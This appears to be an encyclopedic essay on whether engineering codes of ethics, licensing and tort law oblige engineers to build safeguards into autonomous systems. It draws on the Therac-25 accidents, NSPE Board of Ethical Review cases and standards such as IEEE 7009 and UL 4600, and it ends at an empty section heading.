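# Engineers' duty to public welfare and the obligation to build safeguards into autonomous systems

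## The duty to the public and what counts as a safeguard

Most codes of ethics for engineers rank the safety of the public above every other duty. The usual example in the United States is the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), whose first canon, the paramount clause, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Other societies word the rule differently, but NSPE compared the codes of engineering societies and found the same duty at the top of most of them.

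An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include warehouse robots, chatbots and, at least for stretches of road, driver assistance in cars. These systems can hurt people, and engineers often know of a mechanism that would reduce the risk, such as a camera that checks whether the driver is awake. Does the paramount clause, or any related law, require anyone to install it?

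The wording of the clause does not settle this. "Paramount" ranks the public's safety above the employer's schedule and profit, but does not specify what safety requires. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a textbook chapter on engineering ethics, treats the commitment to public welfare mainly as a requirement to reason in a certain way, and leaves what it demands in a given case to professional judgment, on which engineers may disagree. Two engineers may both put safety first and still disagree about whether a design needs a second sensor, and both have arguably followed the clause. An engineer who leaves the sensor out because the shipping date is close has violated it on any reading. The clause therefore rules out certain reasons for choosing a design more readily than it rules out particular designs.

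The NSPE code also applies only to individual engineers, whatever form of business they work in, according to a note at its end. A company that sells a robot without an emergency stop has not violated the code, although some of its engineers may have.

### Codes, licences and torts

A code of ethics is a profession's statement of how its members should behave. Any enforcement comes from the society that wrote it. NSPE set up its Board of Ethical Review in 1954. The board, which has seven licensed engineers, has issued more than 650 opinions on how the code applies to particular situations. These opinions do not punish anyone, and NSPE does not adjudicate ethics disputes between private parties. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for people who work in computing, takes complaints under its code, but only about its own members.

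A licence is a state's permission to practise engineering, and it is backed by a public board with legal powers. Pitts (2024), in *A Comparison between the NSPE Code of Ethics and the Board Rules*, describes the two jobs of Oklahoma's board as admitting qualified applicants and making sure that they then practise as the law intends. NSPE's *What Constitutes Unprofessional Engineering Practice* lists grounds for discipline that include negligence and putting one's seal on plans that somebody else prepared. Penalties vary from state to state.

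A tort is an act or omission that causes a kind of harm for which the law gives a remedy. The injured person enforces tort law by suing for money. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). An employer is ordinarily liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, so a person harmed by an engineer's mistake can sue the company directly.

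### Kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is a feature built into a system to prevent or limit harm when the system, its user or its surroundings fail. The main kinds are these:

- **Interlock:** a device that blocks a dangerous function unless some condition holds. A microwave oven will not start with its door open.
- **Fail-safe state:** a harmless condition that the system drops into when part of it breaks. The brakes of a lift clamp shut when the power goes.
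- **Emergency stop:** a control that lets anyone nearby halt the machine with a single action, like the red button on a factory robot.
- **Limit on where the system will operate:** the software of a driverless taxi, for example, can reject any trip that leaves the district its maker has mapped.
- **Monitoring of the user:** a car can track the driver's eyes and slow down if they stay off the road. An older relative is the hold-to-run control, which keeps a machine moving only while the operator keeps a hand on it.
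- **Refusal or referral to a human:** a chatbot can withhold an answer about lethal doses and give the user the number of a crisis line.

Several of these terms come from machine building. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), an international standard for designers, places safeguards second in an order of protective measures. The designer first tries to remove the hazard by changing the design, then adds safeguards against dangers that cannot reasonably be removed, and finally uses warnings and instructions for whatever danger remains. A warning is therefore not a safeguard in this sense. The designer must also allow for misuse that ordinary human behaviour makes predictable, so a customer's misuse does not by itself settle whether the design was adequate.

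The vocabulary applies to software better than the standard does. ISO defines a machine as something with at least one moving part, and its definition of "failure" excludes anything that consists of software alone. The second exclusion is sound engineering because code does not wear out. When code goes wrong, the mistake was usually there from the beginning but had no effect until particular circumstances arose.

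### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, is the standard example of what can follow when a manufacturer replaces one kind of safeguard with another. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was owned by the Canadian state. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

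The machine treated patients either with an electron beam, which magnets spread to a safe strength, or with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about a hundred times as strong because a filter absorbed so much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If it stopped in the wrong place, the patient could receive the beam with nothing to weaken or spread it.

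On the previous model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. AECL left many of them off the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, and part of it came from an older machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. Later estimates put two of the doses between 13,000 and 20,000 rad, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

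A counter overflow caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. While the operator was setting up the machine, the program ran the same routine hundreds of times and added one to the counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. But the counter occupied one byte of memory, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button just as the counter reached zero, while the turntable was still in the position for lining the patient up with a lamp, and the machine fired at full energy.

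A different bug caused two overdoses in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20 had the same bug but injured no one, because it still had hardware interlocks. Leveson (2017) concluded in *The Therac-25* that nobody can judge software safe or unsafe apart from the machine it controls. She also found that makers of medical devices, aircraft and weapons were still replacing hardware interlocks with code thirty years later.

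After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, a consultant recommended that AECL add a device to check the turntable independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator wrote to ask for one in November 1985, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL did not fit the device. It improved a switch instead and claimed that safety had risen by at least five orders of magnitude. Four of the six overdoses came after the regulator's letter. In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective and insisted on a turntable interlock. The final repairs included a hardware circuit to cut off the beam after one excessive pulse, and a foot switch that the operator had to hold down while parts of the machine moved.

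Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on any single cause. Besides the missing interlocks, they blame poor follow-up of accident reports, weak software practice and risk estimates that nobody could justify. AECL's 1983 safety analysis, for example, put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. Still, of the remedies for these failings, only an independent interlock works whether or not anyone has found the bug.

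### Negligence and product liability

A patient in Marietta, Georgia, who lost a breast and the use of an arm after the first overdose, sued AECL and the hospital. The parties settled. Had she gone to trial for negligence, she would have had to prove four things:

1. **Duty:** the defendant owed her a duty of care.
2. **Breach:** the defendant fell short of the care it owed.
3. **Causation:** the breach caused her injury. She would not have suffered it otherwise, and it was a foreseeable kind of result rather than a remote one.
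4. **Harm:** the injury was of a kind that the law compensates. Courts readily accept bodily injury and are much more reluctant about purely financial loss.

Duty is usually the easiest of the four elements to prove against a manufacturer. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, the duty of reasonable care covers design as well as manufacture and warnings. A contributor to the legal publication Lawfare describes the general duty as one that a company owes to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract, and applies it to the developers of the most advanced AI models. Most of the argument is about breach, because somebody has to decide how much care was reasonable. Causation can also be hard to prove. At Yakima in 1987, the turntable was plainly in the wrong position, and an interlock on it would have kept the beam off.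 AECL never managed to reproduce the malfunction at Hamilton, so a plaintiff there would have found it harder to show which safeguard would have saved her.

In a product liability claim, the plaintiff has to show that a commercial seller supplied a product, that it was defective when supplied, and that the defect injured her. She does not have to show that anyone was careless. A missing safeguard can count as a design defect, under tests that differ between states.

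Neither kind of claim normally requires anyone to build a safeguard before someone is injured. Courts award damages afterward, and manufacturers decide for themselves whether adding an interlock would cost less than facing another lawsuit.

### Reporting, refusing and building

Codes, licensing rules and torts differ in whom they bind, what they require, and who can enforce them. The paramount clause in the NSPE code binds individual engineers, while product liability binds commercial sellers. An injured stranger can sue under product liability but not on the code alone.

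Defining what the engineer must do requires the most care, because a "duty to protect the public" may mean a duty to report a danger, to refuse to approve a dangerous design, or to build the remedy.

Engineering codes are most explicit about reporting. Under the NSPE code, if an engineer's judgment is overruled and life or property is in danger, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. An engineer can do this alone, but reporting does not itself change the machine. After the first Therac-25 overdose, the hospital physicist in Marietta telephoned the manufacturer, AECL, to ask whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. At that time, the law did not require hospitals to report such accidents to the manufacturer or the FDA.

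Refusing approval has more force, provided the work cannot go ahead without the engineer's consent. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at its booster manufacturer, withheld approval for the launch because of the cold. He gave it after his superior asked him to think like a manager, as *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* recounts. The space agency would not have launched without the manufacturer's approval, so a firm refusal would have kept the seven crew members on the ground, although the faulty seals would still have needed to be redesigned.

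Building the remedy takes money, time and authority over the design, which an individual engineer may not have. For an engineer who controls the design, the duty to withhold approval and the duty to build the remedy are nearly the same. If she may not approve a machine without an interlock, she has to add one for the project to continue. For a tester, or a programmer three levels down, the two duties remain very different. The NSPE code does not require engineers to install any particular safeguard.

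Legislators can require companies to build safeguards into their products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) requires manufacturers to fit most machinery with an emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a replacement for them. If a machine's behaviour evolves by itself, its control system must keep it within its defined task and space, and someone must be able to correct the machine at any time. Public authorities supervise the market. Manufacturers have to comply from 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation does not require safeguards in cars, which come under separate European vehicle rules, or in a chatbot on its own, which has no moving parts.

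## What engineering codes of ethics require of a designer

The first American engineering codes put the client or employer ahead of the public. As the philosophers Heinz Luegenbiehl and Michael Davis recount in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (1992), the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told its members in 1912 to treat the interest of a client or employer as their first professional obligation. Their duties to the public were mostly to help people understand engineering and to discourage exaggerated claims about it. By 1915 every major engineering society in the United States had a code, and critics soon complained that the codes focused too much on employers and fellow engineers.

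Engineering codes came to put the public first in stages. In 1946 NSPE's directors approved a short set of canons that a joint committee had drafted. In 1964 the society replaced the canons, and the rules it had added since, with a single code, according to NSPE's history (2026). By the mid-1970s the code required an engineer to "regard his duty to the public welfare as paramount". The Engineers' Council for Professional Development, which wrote a code for all the societies to share, was using today's phrase "hold paramount" by 1977. IEEE, the large society for electrical and electronic engineers, took longer. Its 1979 code called on members to protect the public and speak out against abuses, but did not use the word "paramount". The current *Code of Ethics* of ASCE, the civil engineers' society, requires engineers to "first and foremost, protect" the public.

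Two rules that came closer to requiring safeguards were later dropped. One, a 1954 NSPE canon, required engineers to "guard against" anything in their work that might injure people or damage property. Luegenbiehl and Davis suggest that the drafters may have thought the paramount clause made it redundant, or that it was too much to ask engineers to look after everyone, including a client's employees, and not just the public. Neither reason implies that anyone decided against safeguards.

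The other lost rule, from an earlier version of the NSPE code that the Online Ethics Center reproduces, forbade engineers to seal plans that were "not of a design safe to the public health and welfare" or that departed from accepted standards. The current version mentions only the standards. This may make little difference for a bridge, because the standards are mostly about safety, but it could matter a good deal for a new kind of machine, whose design can be dangerous without breaching any standard if nobody has written one yet.

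### What the codes tell engineers to do

Software developers have two further codes. One is ACM's own. The other is the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, which a joint task force with ACM wrote for software engineers. The four codes give these instructions on safety:

| Code | General duty | Approving a design | Reporting a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Hold public safety paramount | Approve only documents that conform to applicable standards | If someone overrules you and this endangers life or property, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority |
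| IEEE | Hold public safety paramount; strive to comply with ethical design practices | No specific rule | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment |
| ACM | Avoid harm; evaluate systems and their risks thoroughly | If you cannot reliably predict a system's risks, keep reassessing them or do not deploy it | Report signs of risk that might result in harm |
| IEEE Computer Society and ACM | Act consistently with the public interest | Approve software only with a well-founded belief that it is safe | Disclose actual or potential dangers to the appropriate people |

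Most of these verbs describe judging a design or telling somebody about it. ACM's code comes closest to requiring a remedy, because it also calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and mitigating the risks of machine learning systems. Mitigating a risk usually means changing the system, although ACM leaves the choice of measure to the developer.

A programmer who approves a release that meets every applicable standard, while privately doubting its safety, complies with NSPE's rule on approval but breaks the one for software engineers. The software rule is therefore more useful for chatbots and other products that have few settled standards (the next section covers the standards that do exist). But it binds only people who approve software, and a company may never ask most of its programmers to approve anything.

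### An argument for a duty to build safeguards

None of the four codes contains a sentence that requires engineers to build safeguards. Someone who thinks the duty follows anyway could argue like this:

1. An engineer must hold public safety paramount.
2. The system that the engineer is designing will foreseeably injure people.
3. A feasible safeguard would reduce that risk.
4. Nothing of equal rank weighs against the safeguard.
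5. Therefore the engineer must include it.

Suppose a delivery robot shares the pavement with pedestrians, and its designer knows it will sometimes bump into them. A cheap contact sensor would stop the motor when it does. The only objection to the sensor is its price, and under the paramount clause, safety comes before money. The argument looks sound in this case, and few engineers would want to defend leaving the sensor out.

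The argument becomes a problem when it is applied to further safeguards. A second sensor would catch some contacts that the first one misses, a third would catch a few more, and a top speed of one kilometre an hour would prevent most of the remaining injuries. Each would add only expense or inconvenience. If "paramount" means that no amount of money or convenience can outweigh any amount of safety, the argument requires all of these safeguards and, ultimately, that the designer not build the robot.

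Luegenbiehl and Davis try to avoid this result by defining "the public" as people whose lack of information, technical knowledge or time to think leaves them vulnerable to what an engineer does for a client. The engineer must give these people at least the regard that simple decency requires. "The public" cannot mean anyone at all, they argue, because no rational engineer would endorse a code that ruled out aeroplanes, mountain tunnels and chemical plants. It also cannot mean everyone equally, because then a danger that struck only children, or only people with bad lungs, would not count.

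On this reading, a person can be a member of the public with respect to one danger but not another. The Challenger crew knew about the ice on the boosters and could have refused to fly because of it, but nobody had told them about the seals. Robert Lund could therefore have followed the code either by refusing to approve the launch or by insisting that someone brief the astronauts and let them decide.

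By the same reasoning, a driver who understands that a driver-assistance system may miss a stationary lorry, and who can switch it off, is not a member of the public with respect to that danger, but a cyclist in the next lane is. The paramount clause would then support a camera that monitors the driver, but, awkwardly, mainly to protect the cyclist. ISO's order of protective measures is stricter, because under it designers may rely on warnings only for dangers that remain after redesign and safeguards.

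"Simple decency" also leaves open how much protection is enough. It plausibly covers the robot's first sensor and plausibly does not cover the third.

The premise about foreseeable injury depends on what the engineer knows. NSPE's *Balancing Client Directives and Public Welfare*, Case 24-01, concerns an engineer who worried that runoff from a new development might reach a town's drinking water. The client suspended the project before the engineer had assessed the risk. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review held that the engineer had no duty to mention the worry at that point, because it was not yet an established fact. Once further studies had identified the risk, the engineer had to tell the client, and did.

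A designer can foresee an injury without knowing how or to whom it will happen. A company whose chatbot has many millions of users can be nearly certain that some of them are suicidal, even if it cannot predict which conversation will go wrong. A designer who overlooks this might dismiss a danger as too speculative, as AECL did with its risk estimates for the Therac-25.

Safeguards can also cause harm. A car that brakes for a shadow on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. A chatbot that refuses every question about overdoses will refuse a parent whose child has just swallowed a bottle of tablets. The third premise should therefore be about overall risk, and the designer may need to test whether a proposed safeguard reduces it.

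The fourth premise is weaker than it looks because the clause covers "welfare" as well as safety and health. Cleveland State University's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* equates welfare with well-being and lists satisfying relationships, free movement and free expression among its conditions. A driverless taxi that stops whenever its software is unsure protects pedestrians but may strand a passenger who cannot walk home. Both interests fall within the clause, so the word "paramount" cannot rank one above the other. The premise holds when the only objection to a safeguard is that it would cost money or delay the company's plans.

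### Refusing to approve a design

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if this particular engineer has the power to include the safeguard. In an opinion on conflicts of interest, NSPE's Board described engineers as offering their best judgment to clients, who ultimately decide whether to act on it. An engineer can therefore recommend a sensor and have the client reject it.

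The philosopher Richard De George thought that an engineer's duty often ends with reporting a danger to managers. In *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981), he discussed the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Ford had considered a cheap part to protect the tank and left it out. De George argued that the engineers ought to report dangers and possible improvements to their managers, but had no obligation to insist that managers adopt their standards. He thought engineers had no special authority to decide how much safety to buy, or at what price.

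One reply is that a duty to withhold approval lets engineers block any project that needs their consent, as the Challenger launch did. NSPE's code also forbids engineers to complete, sign or seal plans that do not meet applicable engineering standards. If the client or employer insists, engineers must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

If the engineer refuses to approve the delivery robot, the manufacturer could add the contact sensor, redesign the robot so that it weighs too little to hurt anyone, or cancel it. So the argument supports only a duty to withhold approval unless the robot has this sensor or something about as good, which is weaker than the original claim that the engineer must install the sensor.

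If an engineer refuses to approve a dangerous design, the employer can find another who will. Davis's defence of codes addresses this problem. Without a shared code, Luegenbiehl and Davis argue, the engineer's objection is only a personal qualm, which an employer can treat as a defect, like a tendency to make mistakes. If engineers generally put safety first, the replacement will object too. Each engineer therefore has a reason to want the rule, and cannot fairly claim an exception when following it would hurt them. Lund could not excuse approving the launch by citing his job or his company's future, because he would not want other engineers to use the same excuse.

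On this account, anyone who claims to be an engineer has the duty, even without having joined a society or promised anything, because they benefit from other engineers' restraint and owe them the same in return. John Ladd, another philosopher, was more sceptical of codes. In *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics* (1980), he argued that an association cannot make a principle ethical by adopting it. Davis can largely accept this, since his argument rests on what the rule does for engineers and the public rather than on who voted for it.

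The argument depends on engineers following the rule. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that if they did not, the code would have no practical force and Lund would have had to rely on his private judgment. This is a serious problem for AI companies, because many of the people who build chatbots do not think of themselves as engineers in this sense and most need no licence. An employer may therefore have little trouble finding someone who will approve a release.

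The law also limits how far engineers may go in protecting one another from competition. NSPE once banned competitive bidding, arguing that engineers who competed on price would cut corners on safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence and held that a professional association may not restrict competition on the theory that competition itself harms the public. The case was about prices, though, and individual engineers could still refuse to approve a dangerous machine.

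### Three opinions on safety

The Board of Ethical Review has applied the clause requiring engineers to hold public welfare paramount to cases involving software, a driverless car and a frozen sprinkler. It told the engineer to speak up in each case, but the amount of work it expected from the engineer varied considerably.

Case 96-4 concerned an engineer who helped design software for facilities such as nuclear plants and waterworks. The software had passed extensive tests under existing standards, but the engineer knew that a standards body was about to release new draft standards, which the software might not meet. Further tests would be expensive and take at least six months. The client would lose money and fall behind its competitors, and the public would pay higher utility rates in the meantime. The company asked the engineer whether the tests were necessary.

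The Board decided that the engineer had to recommend the tests and explain why. It accepted that the costs mattered but thought they should not influence the technical recommendation. The engineer would do well to write a report on the existing results and the new procedure, which the company could then use to weigh safety against delay. The Board did not decide what the company should do.

NSPE took up the driverless car twenty years later, in *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare* (2017), Case 16-5. A carmaker had hired a licensed engineer as a consultant and assigned the engineer to a risk-assessment team. The team was considering whether, in an unavoidable crash, the software should protect the passengers above all or steer into something like a telephone pole, probably injuring some passengers seriously, to avoid killing a pedestrian or cyclist.

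Drawing on Case 96-4, the Board required the engineer to take a full part in the team's work, state any safety concerns clearly, and explore further technical options that could reduce the risks. If necessary, the engineer should also propose that the company study the system further before using it. The requirement to explore technical options is the closest any of the three opinions comes to a duty to build safeguards. It means the engineer has to look for something better than the two choices presented, such as a lower speed near crossings that might prevent the crash. But the Board did not require the engineer to refuse if the company rejected every option.

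The Board added that the engineer must tell the company that the car's main ethical obligation is "to minimize harm to affect the least number of persons". This combines two aims, reducing the severity of harm and reducing the number of people affected, that conflict in the Board's own example. If the car carries three people, hitting the pole may injure all three, while hitting the pedestrian kills one person. Hitting the pedestrian would then affect fewer people but cause more severe harm. The opinion is a better guide to how an engineer should take part in the design than to what the software should do.

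The Board approved the sprinkler case, Case 21-10, in June 2022 and published it as NSPE's *Protecting Public Health, Safety, and Welfare* (2022). A city had begun to require sprinklers in houses less than eight feet apart, including houses still under construction. A homeowner hired an engineer to design a backyard retaining wall and let the engineer store equipment in the garage. The engineer noticed that the builder had run the new sprinkler pipes through the garage, which was unheated, so the pipes could freeze.

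Frozen pipes could disable the sprinklers or burst and flood the house. The Board held that the engineer had to warn the owner of this in writing, but did not have to investigate the problem or recommend a fix. It relied mainly on the duties to serve a client faithfully and to say when a project will not succeed. It also thought the engineer could reasonably see an imminent risk to the public if the pipes were likely to disable the sprinklers. Sparking wires or a water heater leaking carbon monoxide would have been clearer cases.

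This is the most direct evidence against reading the paramount clause as a general duty to provide safeguards. The sprinkler was itself a safeguard, and the engineer, who had credentials in fire protection, had seen why it might fail. A written warning was enough, even though the remedy might have been as simple as insulating or rerouting the pipe.

### The engineer's assigned role

The sprinkler case probably differs from the other two because of the job that the client or employer had given the engineer. The engineer in the garage had come to design a wall. The software engineer had designed and tested the product, and the company had asked for a recommendation about it. The carmaker had put its consultant on a team whose whole purpose was to find risks and advise on them.

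In *Engineers, responsibility, and the public good*, Budimir (2025) explains engineers' duties by comparing engineers with parents. Everyone should avoid hurting a child, but a parent must also feed and house that child, because taking on a role brings duties that other people do not have. The Board seems to apply the same idea within the profession. Any engineer who notices a serious danger should warn somebody, and an engineer whose assignment includes that danger must do more.

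The Board's stricter opinions fit this explanation. In Case 24-01, the drainage engineer's contract included making sure that runoff would not affect the town's drinking water. When the client refused to pay for protective measures, the Board held that the engineer could not ethically continue with the project. It relied on a 1984 opinion in which it had found that an engineer violated the code by continuing to work after a client refused to pay for a full-time representative on a dangerous construction site.

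NSPE's *Public Health and Safety*, Case 18-9, shows that an engineer's duty to protect the public can go beyond what local rules require. The result in Case 24-01 might have rested on local environmental rules, which already required protection for the drinking water, but the housing project in Case 18-9 was on a stretch of coast with no building code. The developer had hired an engineer to assess the project's flood risk. The engineer concluded that the houses should be able to withstand a 100-year storm surge, and the developer refused because of the cost. The Board told the engineer to keep trying to persuade the developer and, if that failed, to withdraw.

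Case 18-9 is a useful precedent for autonomous systems because no standard applied to the design. If the Board reasoned the same way about a warehouse robot, an engineer whose job was to assess its risks could not excuse an inadequate emergency stop by saying that no rule required a better one. She would have to argue for a better stop and leave the project if the company refused, but she would not have to build it herself.

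An engineer outside the design team is obliged to do less, even when the danger is grave. In NSPE's *Public Welfare*, Case 08-10, a colleague asked an engineer at a medical equipment company to look at an infant respirator. The engineer thought that a misplaced relief valve might let the pressure in a baby's lungs rise too high. When the manager had not fixed the problem a month after hearing about it, the engineer threatened to go to a federal regulator. The Board found the threat premature, noting that the engineer had not taken part in the design decisions, had no particular expertise in respirators and might not know all the facts. It wanted the engineer to try other channels inside the company first.

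As that list shows, knowledge, expertise and the seriousness of the danger matter as well as role. These often vary with role, and the Board has never set out a formula for combining the factors. The sprinkler case is the best evidence that role has some weight of its own, because the engineer in that case had relevant expertise.

The Board has also begun to consider AI, though as a tool that engineers use. NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) announced five new opinions that September, including Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In that case, an environmental engineer used unfamiliar AI software to draft plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure and reviewed the results only cursorily. The client found that some dimensions did not line up and that the plans lacked key safety features that local regulations required.

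The Board found the engineer at fault for sealing the plans without having directed and checked the AI's work, which needed at least as much scrutiny as a person's. It did not object to the use of AI as such. Under this opinion, the engineer who approves a design is responsible for a missing safeguard, whatever produced the first draft. The opinion does not cover the developers of the drafting software, or whether they should have made it flag missing safety features.

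If the Board took up such a case, its emphasis on roles would create a difficulty, because the company assigns those roles. A developer assigned to reduce harm to a chatbot's users would have to look for safeguards and press for them. Another who maintains the billing page and happens to see an alarming conversation might only have to report it. If the company assigned nobody to protect users, the Board's opinions would offer little basis for saying that any particular engineer had failed to build the safeguard.

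## What professional bodies and technical standards say about autonomous systems

Engineering societies also publish policy statements and technical standards for whole classes of machine. In the policy statements, they advise governments and companies on how a technology should develop. The standards set out how designers should build a system or check that it is safe. Both are more specific than the paramount clause, and the standards come closest to specifying which safeguard an engineer should include.

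### Policy statements

NSPE's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2018 guide for regulators and manufacturers, sets out twelve standards for judging whether an autonomous vehicle is ready for the road. Under some of these standards, manufacturers should build in safeguards by providing back-up operating systems, keeping manual controls in every vehicle however autonomous it is, and retaining existing safety devices until the accident record justifies removing them. Others cover processes such as assessing risks and reporting every incident. The guide also calls for a third party, who could be a licensed engineer or someone else with suitable qualifications, to verify that the vehicle drives safely before the manufacturer puts more of them on the road.

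NSPE's rule on manual controls shows the danger of specifying a safeguard too early. The rule is meant to let occupants move the vehicle to safety, which makes sense if one of them can drive. But a driverless taxi may be carrying someone who is drunk, blind or twelve years old, and a steering wheel could then be a hazard. A stop button and a remote operator might protect such a passenger better. NSPE calls its standards "outcome-based", and this one would fit that description better if it required the outcome without specifying the device.

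In a press release, *Newly Issued Federal Autonomous Vehicle Guidelines Fail to Address Major Safety Implications*, NSPE objected that the US road safety regulator's guidelines let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Its main request on federal policy was for certification by a third party "in the decision chain" whose duty to the public overrides competitive pressure, by which it meant a licensed engineer. NSPE asked California's Department of Motor Vehicles for both certification by the manufacturer and independent testing by licensed engineers.

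NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774—Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety. The current version adds people who deploy them and says that everyone it covers should meet the same standards as licensed engineers (a later section covers licensing). It also calls for rigorous testing, continuous monitoring, and as much care over upgrades as over the original launch. Care over upgrades matters for chatbots because a company can replace the model behind one without its users noticing. The statement does not name any particular safeguard.

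In comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) proposed that the person in charge of an AI project should be able to approve or reject its features. In comments to the White House budget office, NSPE recommended third-party verification, with a licensed engineer in "responsible charge" of evaluating the risks. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* defines the term as direct control and personal supervision of the work from conception to completion, so an engineer who only reads the safety report a week before launch would not qualify. But an engineer who controls only the risk evaluation could discover that an interlock is missing and be unable to have it added, so the third-party engineer also needs the power to reject features.

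NSPE represents licensed engineers, so it stands to gain from rules that require companies to hire them. The Therac-25 case still gives the proposal some support, because AECL was able to ignore its consultant's advice.

Most other societies have been less specific. ASCE's policy on AI (2024) covers civil engineers who use it and keeps them responsible for the work. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide to the ethics of autonomous systems, sets out general principles. NSPE's *The Ethical Way To Design Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2018) lists the second version's five principles as respect for human rights, attention to well-being, accountability, transparency and minimising misuse. They don't specify particular safeguards, such as an emergency stop on a robot.

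The exception is ACM, whose 2023 principles for generative AI do name a safeguard. They oppose letting any high-risk system operate without adequate safeguards, including a "human in the loop". Nobody can approve every answer a chatbot gives to millions of users before they see it, so for a chatbot the phrase would have to mean someone who can step in when a conversation goes wrong.

### Fail-safe design under IEEE 7009

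The initiative behind *Ethically Aligned Design* also set up working groups to write technical standards. One of them produced IEEE 7009-2024, which IEEE (2024) describes as a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the document that authorised work on the standard, justifies the work on the grounds that a system that keeps running after a malfunction can harm people and that developers need clear criteria for ending a compromised operation safely. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) lists stress from the surroundings, worn components, and a system's inadequate model of its environment as sources of failure. An inadequate model can cause a failure even when nothing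 has broken, so designers have to plan for that case too.

Ken Wallace, who chairs the working group, calls the standard a "requirement-based framework" in an introduction to its evidence base. A designer who works from requirements starts with a possible failure and states what the system must do about it. She then builds a mechanism that does this and tests whether it meets the requirement. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a separate catalogue for assessing AI systems, shows how much detail a fail-safe requirement needs:

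- **Trigger:** the error or threshold that sets off the mechanism.
- **Response time:** the longest acceptable delay before it acts.
- **Fail-safe state:** the condition that the system should end up in.
- **Reliability:** how dependably the system reaches that state.
- **Tolerable damage:** the most harm that the designer can justify on the way there.

"The robot shall stop safely" covers only the third item, and vaguely.

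The IEEE 7009 working group originally planned procedures for testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong, but the published scope does not mention the scale. Without one, a hospital choosing between two robots could ask whether each maker had followed the standard but would have no grades to compare.

An IEEE group is now writing the *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024), an extension that IEEE approved as a project in November 2024. It will cover ways to intervene when a system already in operation starts behaving abnormally.

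### Standards for vehicles and robots

Carmakers use ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, for malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working. They use a separate standard, ISO 21448, from 2022, for dangers that arise without any malfunction, because the system's performance is limited or people misuse it in foreseeable ways, as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains. For example, ISO 21448 covers a camera that works as designed but cannot see into low sun. Both standards address fallback manoeuvres, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026).

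*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that two other standards are insufficient for self-driving cars, partly because machine learning behaves probabilistically. It proposes using UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A company that claims its robot will never stay in a traffic lane after losing its camera, for example, would have to explain why and produce the test results. The standard includes long lists of things to consider, but UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* warns that these are not exhaustive and that meeting the requirements is "necessary,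 but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

IEEE 7009 covers one type of safeguard, the fail-safe mechanism, in any autonomous system, while UL 4600 covers the whole argument that a product is safe and was written mainly with road vehicles in mind. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls UL 4600 "non-prescriptive". A company can leave out a particular sensor if it has good evidence that the vehicle is safe without it. This flexibility is useful when a better device becomes available, but it makes UL 4600 a weak basis for saying that anyone had to install a particular device.

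ISO revised its standards for industrial robots in 2025, while its standard for personal care robots dates from 2014. These standards cover physical behaviour such as collision forces and emergency stops, according to *ARC* (2026). *Embodied AI* (2025) argues that even the recent updates do not address highly autonomous robots capable of advanced reasoning.

None of these fits a pavement delivery robot neatly, because it is neither a factory arm nor a car. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition of UL 4600, states that many of its prompts are expected to apply to other ground vehicles, but it does not attempt to give full lists for them, so the robot's designer has to work out most of the dangers herself.

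### From a hazard to a safeguard

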